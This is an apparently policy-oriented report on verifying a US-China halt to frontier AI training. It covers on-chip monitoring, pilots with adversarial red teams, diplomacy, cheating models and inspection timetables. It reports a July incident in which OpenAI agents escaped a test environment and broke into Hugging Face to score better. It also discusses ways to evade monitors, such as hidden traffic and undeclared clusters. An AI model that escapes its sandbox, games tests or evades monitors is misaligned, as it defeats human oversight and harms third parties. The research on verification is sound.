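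Amodo estimates from tests on Nvidia H200 hardware that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Doing this weekly would take up less than half a per cent of the tray's working time. If the tray had 15 terabytes of disks, wiping it could take more than 24 hours, which is more than a seventh of each week. In Amodo's test, a disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160 over a full wipe. Amodo plans to try writing to several disks at once, and asks whether data centres could keep their storage separate from the chips.

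**Power sensors.** A chip uses more electricity when it does more work, so sensors can show whether it is running and roughly how much it computes. They are well suited to confirming a shutdown but much less useful for checking inference, because the estimate is too rough. The startup Lucid Computing is aiming for an error of no more than 10 per cent. Over a month, 10 per cent of the work of 10,000 H100s is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the main limit. Sensors could help inspectors find large discrepancies, but ruling out a banned run would require other evidence.

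**Security built into chips.** Some AI chips can already prove which software they are running, using a feature called confidential computing. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, such features exist only as a patchwork, but engineers could extend them to a whole data centre and combine them with cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. Baker and colleagues think on-chip security could eventually give the most detailed view of what chips do. It also requires the most trust, since each government would have to believe that the other's suppliers had not built in a secret weakness. Some existing chips may be so insecure that owners would have to replace them.

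### The pilots

IFP says that, "by some optimistic measures", barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, and it considers none of the technologies mature. Amodo and Lucid Computing are among the organizations trying to turn proposals into working equipment.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes its pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Such a system might test claims such as that a group of chips "is only being used for inference and not training", which inspectors would need to know under a halt.

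Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. The project uses two servers with eight H100s each, the largest cluster that the draft agreement would leave undeclared. Lucid's equipment has to establish where the chips are, what workloads they run and which model they have loaded, while the institute's researchers use them for real work.

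The institute also runs an independent team that tries to defeat the system. Lucid does not see the team's plans in advance, and the two sides agreed before testing to publish the results whether or not the team succeeds. This makes the project more informative than a demonstration by the equipment's builders. Most of the trial inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention had no such team.

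Even a complete success would leave a large gap. Lucid says its system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. The system also provides no information about undeclared chips. According to Lucid, a review of the field by Amodo found good progress on the mathematical methods but judged other areas "not on track": the security of the computers that repeat the calculations, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits. At the time of that review, nobody had begun adversarial tests of recomputation.

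### Has the research stopped?

Banned research leaves much less physical evidence than a banned training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The draft would let anyone keep up to twice that capacity undeclared, and Scher knows of no way to find all clusters this small.

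However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers who want to improve the best models have to test their ideas on more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice. The draft also requires any training run above 10^22 FLOP to use only methods from an approved list. A secret team that discovered a better method could not openly use it on monitored chips. Scher considers this check especially valuable, although the team could still use the method on hidden chips.

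Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify a halt. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be the easiest to introduce. Scher cites an American programme against financial fraud that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

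These methods have a reasonable chance of working because relatively few people can do the research. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, few enough for authorities to identify most and interview many. Most would probably obey the law. Scher informally guesses that a ban would reduce the total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by roughly 1 to 10 per cent a year, rather than by two-thirds, and the draft's limits would last much longer.

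But that guess, and the value of whistleblowers, depend on research needing many people. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. People who refuse to join a secret project, or who join and later report it, would then be less of an obstacle. A government might need little more than hidden chips and a copy of a capable model, so confirming that research had stopped would depend mostly on finding secret data centres, which Scher already considers the hardest part of the problem.

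## Do the United States and China have reasons to accept each other's inspectors?

Inspectors can search for secret data centres only in countries that admit them. The United States and China each have a reason to want inspectors in the other's data centres, but neither seems to have offered to open its own. The earlier breakthroughs suggest that such an offer is more likely when the two sides are roughly equal, they fear the same outcome, their leaders will take political risks for a deal, and neither could win outright by cheating. In late 2026 the two countries only partly meet the first two conditions, probably don't meet the third, and may not meet the fourth.

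### A request from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The number of names had reached 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about the letter. It was nearly 1,400 by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

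The companies' leaders supported the idea too. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of the most advanced models.

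An incident in July had added to their alarm. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to score better on the test.

Industry support removes one possible obstacle, as it did in the chemical weapons talks, but only governments can admit foreign inspectors. A halt that bound everyone would also protect the companies now in the lead. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks it was once reasonable to ask whether the companies' warnings served their competitive interests, but she now finds their concerns much harder to dismiss.

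Chinese officials have more reason for suspicion. Willison quotes a separate statement on openly released models in which Amodei warned that authoritarian states might overtake the United States in AI.

### Talks without inspectors

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agree in San Francisco to start government talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Officials hold a first round in Geneva |
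| November 2024 | The two governments reach an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control |
| May 2026 | Xi and Donald Trump agree in Beijing to hold government talks on AI |
| 20 September 2026 | The United States proposes that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents |
| 26 September 2026 | Both governments announce an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

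The 2024 Geneva meeting on AI showed that the two governments wanted different things from the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, since the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise relations, and the United States as a way to manage risks from the technology.

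US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented it as a communication channel, not anything like a treaty. Six days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed that China had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and to a round of talks in November.

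By 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Since then, neither government seems to have announced that the November round took place.

The channel has a promising precedent. In September 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up centres for missile-launch notices, and the Soviet centre later ran the INF inspections. But the INF Treaty was signed about three months after that agreement, whereas the United States and China are not known to be negotiating any treaty on AI.

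An alert system also depends on companies noticing what their own systems have done. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests.

The Shenzhen understanding is even vaguer. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be able to launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement and reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side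 has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, since a satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target.

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But nothing they have agreed on AI has required a risk comparable to the one Gorbachev took when he had to overrule his generals to admit inspectors. In September Leicht wrote that Trump had indicated he was not interested in pacing AI development, and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

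Prospects for arms control in general are also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The United States and China have never had a treaty under which they inspect each other's weapons. But both admit OPCW inspectors to their chemical plants, so neither rejects foreign inspectors on principle.

### Seven months apart

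*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That gap is much smaller than the nuclear gap in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan and the Soviet Union was three years from its first nuclear test. The gap in chips is larger. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

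A halt would freeze China in second place. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it there permanently, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. The obvious way to do that is to limit China's supply of chips. On 16 November the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

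NATO's dual-track decision of 1979 paired a threat with an offer, and the Soviet Union eventually gave up its missiles partly to get rid of the American ones. The United States has not made a similar offer on chips. In September Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said that chip export controls were not part of the talks, although Stanciuc writes that Beijing has wanted to reopen them more consistently than any other issue.

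The threat may also weaken with use. Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent has noticed that China is ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, while it builds up its own supply.

A time limit might make it easier for China to accept being behind. Finke considers a cap on the computation used in training, which would not stop AI from improving in other ways. He recommends keeping the cap for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a leading data centre has been built. China would still start out behind, and could fall further behind if the United States used the time to make more chips. A limit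 on making new chips would address that problem, but China would probably resist one that applied before its own industry had caught up.

### Afraid of AI, or of each other?

Xi's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he takes the loss of human control seriously, at least in public. But when Amodei called for pacing in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks the reaction partly reflected China's opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. He thinks China may change its position if its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

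American officials also worry about China at least as much as about AI itself. In November Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were using in cyberattacks, was for American companies to stay ahead. That is a reason to speed up AI development, whereas fear that any country's AI, including one's own, might escape control would be a reason to halt it.

Finke argues that governments accepted IAEA inspections, despite the expense and the loss of sovereignty, because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. He assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would fear AI about as much as nuclear war. He notes that many leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with that from nuclear war. But his assumption covers only governments that are already willing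 to negotiate, so it is not evidence that the American and Chinese governments are willing to do so.

Even governments that share a strong fear may not let inspectors in. The test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis left out underground tests, because verifying a ban on them would have required inspectors. Governments that want to halt AI training can't avoid inspections as easily, because satellites cannot find small clusters or tell training from inference.

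### Is there a prize worth cheating for?

"If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," Bessent said of China in September. If he is right, the country that is ahead has little reason to halt training, and both countries have a strong reason to cheat.

Suppose that inspectors catch every failed attempt to cheat and that cheating costs nothing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, they can then deter cheating only if its chance of success in a given period, multiplied by the value of the prize, is no more than the value of the deal. If winning the race were worth 100 times as much as the deal, deterrence would require a secret project's chance of success to be at most 1 per cent per period. Besides catching cheats, inspectors would therefore have to make success very unlikely, for instance by accounting for so many chips that a secret project could not get enough of them.

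Wagman argues that neither the United States nor China would gain from AI that copies itself, evades oversight or builds its successors without human control. A government that agreed would see little benefit in building advanced AI first, while one that expected to keep control would see an enormous benefit. Much of the dispute about whether a lead is decisive is therefore about safety, and evidence that advanced models are hard to control would weaken the case for racing.

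The country that is ahead must also judge how long its lead will last. In 1947 the United States rejected a Soviet offer of modest nuclear inspections, and two years later it lost its monopoly on the bomb. Axios reports that openly released Chinese models are closing the gap with American ones. If the American government expected the gap to keep closing, it might prefer to negotiate while it was still ahead. But if it expected AI to speed up AI development, it might expect its lead to grow and prefer to continue training.

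The United States would gain more from cheating than China would. If China trained models in secret at its previous pace, it would need about seven months to match the American ones, unless it stole them. The United States, if it cheated, would extend its lead from the first day. China therefore has especially good reason to want inspectors in American data centres.

### Confidence without trust

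Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, thinks the two countries do not need to trust each other. Each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other is holding back too. Verification cannot be perfect, but the parties could make cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences so severe, that complying becomes the better choice.

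She would have governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of its own research, growing attempts by models to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in the use of computing power. When the signs appeared, governments would slow or pause specified kinds of development. She would not try to negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of development.

The INF Treaty supports her main point, because American and Soviet officials carried it out without trusting each other. But confidence that the other side is complying removes only the fear of cheating. The fear that inspectors will learn too much has also held up inspection.

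Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would be close to the methods that keep American companies ahead, and perhaps to secret government work, since Singer describes AI companies as central collaborators in American national security. American inspectors in China might find chips smuggled in despite the export controls. They would also see how well Chinese chips perform, and a government that is behind may not want its rival to know by how much. Khrushchev seems to have refused inspectors partly for that reason.

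Wagman's plan would let development continue, which both governments would find easier to accept than a complete shutdown, but it would require much more revealing inspections. Under a shutdown, inspectors would only need to confirm that chips were off. To watch for her warning signs, they would have to know what the newest models could do and how researchers were using them.

Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access to their models, records and communications. This could get companies used to being watched. Wagman objects that neither the United States nor China would learn from this whether the other was complying.

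The United States is no more certain than China to accept inspectors. It retreated from its own demands for broad inspections in both the missile and the chemical weapons talks, and it might do so again if China agreed to let inspectors into its data centres and expected equal access in return.

### What Chinese authors say

Chinese officials have mostly spoken in favour of dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in May the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote the technology's development and improve its governance. A text from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the 2023 agreement to hold talks as pioneering formal communication in an "emerging strategic field".

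ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the September summit's emphasis on regular contact between officials as an attempt to make stability outlast the leaders' personal diplomacy. None of these statements mentions inspectors.

Chinese scholars have begun to discuss verification directly. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, through the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They argue that verification could make each country more confident that the other was keeping its AI safety commitments, and so widen the range of risks on which the two could cooperate. The paper examines how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It also discusses three kinds of verification,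 based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and how the two countries might develop methods that both would trust.

Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing involving public authorities and industry. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI systems, which may need more ambitious measures.

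The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggests that the two countries start smaller, by sharing ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. Neither would have to open a data centre to the other's inspectors, and their experts would get used to working together.

Shih and colleagues wrote as researchers, with less official standing than the Soviet delegates in Geneva in 1958. Even those delegates did not commit their government when they accepted inspection.

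## Which delays could be shortened for an AI training halt?

The wait after the American and Chinese governments decide to accept inspection is easier to control than the timing of the decision itself, which nobody can schedule. In the past, this wait has lasted from 17 days in Syria to more than ten years for Open Skies. There is a precedent for shortening every stage of it, though usually with drawbacks.

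### Building the tools before anyone agrees

The seismologists who prepared for a test ban saved nearly five years by designing their network before negotiations opened. By contrast, the United States was still developing the X-ray machine for Votkinsk when it signed the INF Treaty, and the machine started routine work 27 months later. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker advised building an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

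IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, to do this for AI by leading a consortium with industry. The consortium would arrange access to hardware for research teams, since a single rack-sized AI system can cost more than $3 million. It would also run a contest in which teams receive small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected, or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP cites Project Vela as a precedent and describes it as a way to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. Vela is a stronger precedent than that description suggests, because Eisenhower's government started it years before there was a treaty.

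The research would be cheap by the standards of the AI industry. A more serious problem is that tests which expose a tool's weaknesses also show cheats how to beat it. Daley proposes publishing some of the results and leaving the most sensitive tests to a panel that both sides trust. The panel would release only its conclusions and how certain it was of them.

How long the research would take depends on what the tools have to withstand. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that the confidential computing built into some current chips is probably good enough to start with commercial models, but he would not rely on it against the American or Chinese government. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to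 develop chips that could resist capable states. Producing the new chips might then take another four years, although they think owners could adapt existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026), an online post, estimates which measures governments could securely introduce with one year's notice.

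| Measure | Ready with a year's notice? |
|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables between racks of chips | Yes |
| Limiting how much data a rack can send and receive | Yes |
| Recomputing a sample of outputs | Probably, though cheats might still hide data in 1 per cent of the traffic |
| Wiping memory | Perhaps not, because the wipe would have to cover more than 99.99 per cent of it |
| Accounting for nearly all of the chips' work or memory | Probably, but nobody had demonstrated a robust version |

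After about a week on the question, Clymer first concluded that nobody yet knew whether such tools could be ready quickly. He talked to more people and later added a more optimistic note, saying he thought developers could produce the measures at short notice and would probably have prototypes of some within months. He named recomputation and memory accounting as probably workable. Amodo's pilot of recomputation fits that forecast, but a working prototype would still need more development before it could withstand a hostile government's attempts to defeat it.

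### Hiring inspectors before ratification

The United States founded its inspection agency 49 days after signing the INF Treaty and chose its inspectors months before the Senate voted on the treaty. Governments could set up an AI inspectorate just as early, but they would have more trouble staffing it. In 1988 the American armed forces already employed the linguists and missile officers the agency needed. Very few people work on technical verification of AI, and many of the people who know how to run a large AI cluster work for the companies they would have to inspect.

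A full shutdown would need fewer specialists, because inspectors would mostly count chips, attach seals and maintain cameras. The IAEA has long experience of this work, and Scher and colleagues cite its more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. They also point out that American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, so there is a precedent for a permanent official presence in a private building, although foreign inspectors would be new.

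Scher and colleagues want much of this work done before their proposed agreement takes effect. Governments would train staff and prepare secure buildings for chips from small clusters. AI companies could install cameras and data limits themselves, so inspectors would only have to check the equipment when they arrived.

Work done before a treaty takes effect may be wasted. The United States took that risk with the INF Treaty and used the preparations within months. The test-ban organisation has trained inspectors for decades, but they still have no right to carry out inspections.

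### Starting from an existing text

Negotiators would have plenty of drafts to work from. *Is a pause enforceable?* introduces a paper that compares eight published proposals for treaties or for ways to switch AI off. But a draft saves little time if governments disagree about what it should say. The United States presented a complete draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1984, nine years before states signed the final text.

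The committee that wrote the IAEA's model agreement finished in nine months, partly because experts had already done much of the technical preparation. The AI drafts lack this preparation. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring chip factories to unwritten annexes, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses. Definitions and procedures were among the things that took years in the chemical weapons talks.

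The draft AI agreement copies one shortcut that worked for the INF Treaty. The INF negotiators left many practical details for officials to settle after the treaty was signed. The AI agreement's technical body could likewise revise definitions and inspection methods later. In an emergency, its director could change the limits on training immediately, and the change could stand for up to 30 days before the American and Chinese governments had to approve it.

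Governments could also freeze training first and write the full agreement afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, takes this approach in its Plan A. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would declare its computing infrastructure and the world would pause new training runs before a long period of negotiation. Iran's 2013 interim deal similarly limited enrichment for the 20 months that negotiators needed to finish the full deal. The danger is that a full agreement never follows. North Korea's 1994 freeze put off access to the suspicious sites, and the deal later collapsed.

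### Agreeing without a treaty vote

Governments could save the most time on ratification, because they may be able to skip it. The Stockholm Document was a political commitment and took effect about three months after the talks ended. Iran's interim deal took effect in 57 days. An American president could probably make a similar commitment to China without the Senate's consent. Unlike the chemical weapons and Open Skies treaties, a halt that began with only two countries would not have to wait for dozens of parliaments.

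An unratified commitment is easier to abandon. The United States left the full Iran deal in 2018, less than three years after agreeing to it. It also left two ratified treaties, INF and Open Skies, but it stayed in each of them for much longer.

Congress might have to act because most American AI chips belong to companies, and the government would need legal authority to let foreign inspectors in. After the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States needed 32 months to pass a law and write regulations for its chemical industry. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation, to move chips into monitored buildings. Congress could remove much of the delay by passing a law on inspectors' access in advance, to take effect if an agreement is reached.

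### Practising together

American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions about eight months after their leaders endorsed the idea. For AI, Daley recommends joint tests in short cycles, beginning with unofficial or parallel national exercises, before governments commit to positions they would find hard to give up. IFP suggests American officials use their new dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

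Friendly organisations have already run a small trial. Harack describes how Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data without having to reveal that data to each other. The trial resembles the early chemical inspections in which only the host's own citizens took part. The trial shows that the procedure works, but not that rivals would trust it.

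The United States and China could learn more by trying to deceive each other's instruments on a few servers running openly released models. Because these servers would hold few secrets, the tests would put little at risk, but they would also do little to reassure officials who worry about the most sensitive sites.

### Are better tools needed at all?

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, think governments could begin without any of these tools. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. Inspectors could question staff, enter data centres, and read, but not change, messages, code, work logs and records of chip activity. Companies already keep most of these records, so inspectors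 would mainly need permission to see them, and AI systems could help them search for violations.

Inspectors with this much access could check rules much more specific than a halt. A government could, for example, forbid AI systems to do AI research on their own, or allow further training only in medicine. Choussat and Khoja conclude that a global slowdown is "just a question of political will".

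IFP agrees with Choussat and Khoja that governments could make a reliable deal today by using large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. But it considers those measures so intrusive that, without better tools, "pacing" AI could in practice mean pausing it. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a government would lose by admitting inspectors. Choussat and Khoja think it would lose little, because rivals can already steal AI companies' secrets. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems, and a foreign government can bribe them, threaten them or hack their computers.

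That is probably too optimistic. If China could already get everything it wanted, its models might not trail American ones by seven or eight months, although a shortage of chips explains some of that gap. Spies usually get fragments, while inspectors would see complete records every day and could ask the staff to explain them. Inspectors might also come across secret government work. IFP wants American companies to protect their models better against theft, and the more they succeed, the more China would gain from official access.

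Choussat and Khoja also rely heavily on the Cold War, when, they write, American and Soviet inspectors entered each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. The INF Treaty was more restrictive. Its inspectors counted missiles at listed sites, could not ask about warheads, and had to stay outside the plant at Votkinsk. Inspectors have had access as broad as whole-lab inspection in Iraq, which had just lost a war, and in South Africa, which had chosen to give up its bomb.

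Whole-lab inspection would still make it hard to cheat inside an inspected company, because many employees would have to stay silent and somebody would have to falsify a consistent set of records. A government would more likely put a secret project somewhere else. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for such projects by comparing chip makers' sales records with the declared chips, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. That would probably expose a very large data centre, but the gaps in past sales records could still hide enough chips for a banned run.

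Baker and colleagues support part of Choussat and Khoja's case, since they think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. A slowdown therefore does not have to wait for new technology. But better tools would let each government reveal less, which would reduce the political will needed for a deal.

### Can better monitoring make a deal harder?

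Daley doubts that better tools always help, because an instrument that detects more violations may also reveal more secrets. A series of simple reports on chip use could show how often a company runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's chips are. A government also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems might learn from stored data. It may respond by restricting access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the other country can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying.

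A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose that a government will sign only if it gets an amount A of assurance, and that its rival is willing to give up at most an amount S of secrets. Each unit of access provides a units of assurance and reveals s units of secrets. The government needs A/a units of access, which reveal sA/a units of secrets, so a deal is possible only if:

s/a ≤ S/A

If a new tool doubles both a and s, the left-hand side does not change. If it doubles a but triples s, the left-hand side grows by half and a deal becomes harder, as Daley fears. A deal can also become harder if domestic opponents respond to a better tool by raising A.

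Technical advances can make inspections harder or easier to agree on. In 1991 American defence officials became less willing to accept chemical inspections because they feared that inspectors with a sensitive instrument could learn a military secret by analysing vapour from a factory. Better seismic stations, by contrast, let the United States learn more about Soviet tests without exposing Soviet bases, so it asked for fewer inspections. But Latter's theory of explosions in cavities gave opponents of a test ban a reason to demand more inspections.

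Negotiators have often solved the problem by limiting what an instrument can do. They capped the resolution of Open Skies cameras, changed the X-ray system at Votkinsk, and let hosts restrict chemical analysis to listed substances. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives another example from the INF Treaty, a radiation detector that let inspectors tell types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off, with little disruption to the host.

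Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability. The inspected side should be able to check that the monitors collected and passed on only what they needed to judge compliance. Harack thinks software suits this better than people do, because both governments can read every byte of a program and confirm that it does not store or send anything else, while nobody can prove what a human inspector will remember.

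Nuclear inspectors have found this difficult. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that some measurements of warheads contain so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive. An information barrier would protect the data, but both sides would still have to trust its hardware. Daley himself says it is still conjecture that AI monitoring is filterable against a determined state.

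In Daley's example, two countries agree to declare their largest training runs but keep developing AI. The problem would be smaller in a shutdown. If all the chips were off, the sensor readings would be the same every day and reveal nothing about anyone's research, although the list of chips would still show how much computing power each country had. Daley's warning applies most strongly to whole-lab inspection, in which inspectors would see nearly everything to check a few rules.

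### Three timetables

Past cases and current estimates give a rough idea of the time from a decision to a first inspection. That period starts when both leaders agree to a halt and accept inspection in principle. The estimate for the shutdown assumes that they sign a short framework the same day, as the United States and Russia did for Syria. For the ban that allows inference, the period ends when inspectors can first check what running chips are doing.

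| Stage | Full shutdown | Inspectors inside companies | Training ban that allows inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the rules | 57 days, as for Iran's interim deal | 271 days, as for the IAEA's model agreement | 271 days, as for the IAEA's model agreement |
| Preparing to inspect | About 156 days, from the INF signature to the end of the mock inspections | 206 days, from the INF signature to the first inspections, including ratification | 365 days, by Clymer's estimate, to about 840 days, as for the X-ray machine at Votkinsk |
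| **Total** | **About 213 days (7 months)** | **477 days (16 months)** | **636 to about 1,111 days (21 to 37 months)** |

In the last column, ratification adds nothing to the total because it could take place while engineers were building the tools.

In these totals, preparation starts only once the rules are settled. If governments trained inspectors while they negotiated, a shutdown could begin in about five months. In 1991 UNSCOM borrowed experts and made its first inspection in 67 days, but Iraq was in no position to bargain over the procedures. Choussat and Khoja might object that inspectors could enter companies much sooner than 16 months. Inspections could start in about seven months with an executive agreement and rules as short as those for a shutdown. But the two governments would have to decide very quickly what foreign inspectors could read inside their most valuable companies,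 and an American court might still ask what law allowed the inspections.

The longer timetables could also be far too short. Negotiators needed five and a half years to finish the chemical weapons treaty after the Soviet Union accepted inspections it could not refuse. If settling the AI rules took that long, the first inspection would come six to eight years after the decision, except under a shutdown.

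Research done before the decision would most help the ban that allows inference. If the tools were already tested and ready to install, it would take 16 months, the same as putting inspectors inside companies, which would save 5 to 21 months. Governments could also shut everything down first and switch chips back on once they could monitor them. By these figures, the first inspection would then come after seven months, but people would have to do without AI services for another 14 to 30 months.

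These totals don't include the search for small clusters. Scher and colleagues propose giving authorities ten days to register clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, 100 days for those of more than 100, and until the second year for the rest.

### Doubling every seven months

IFP reports that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued and companies kept training until the first inspection, models could by then do tasks twice as long under a shutdown, almost five times as long under a system with inspectors inside companies, and between 8 and 37 times as long under a ban that allowed inference. These figures are the worst case, since companies could stop training on the day of the decision, and intelligence services would have some chance of noticing a large violation.

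If the decision were made on 1 January 2027, inspectors could check a shutdown in August 2027 and enter companies in April 2028. They could check a ban that allowed inference between September 2028 and January 2030. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation of AI research by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, a research organisation, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments acted. If AI research were fully automated by 2028, inspectors would clearly be in place in time only for the shutdown.

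Plan A itself allows more time. Under the plan, as Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Gan, an economist, models how long such a pause could last. In his example, the weaker country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after 24 months the weaker one could secretly catch up in less than six months, even though nobody's models had improved.

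As that time shrinks, deterring a secret project requires more monitoring. Once it falls below about seven months, the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from the pause. In Gan's example, this happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 32, and doubling it makes a pause unworkable from the start. If the pause began on the day of the decision, monitoring tools that arrived in month 21 would come too late to extend the pause.

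Gan took his inputs from a scenario, not from measurements, so the month itself means little. He also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the risk that inspectors learn too much. But the mechanism is plausible, and it gives governments a reason to limit chip production during a halt, which the draft agreement would allow.

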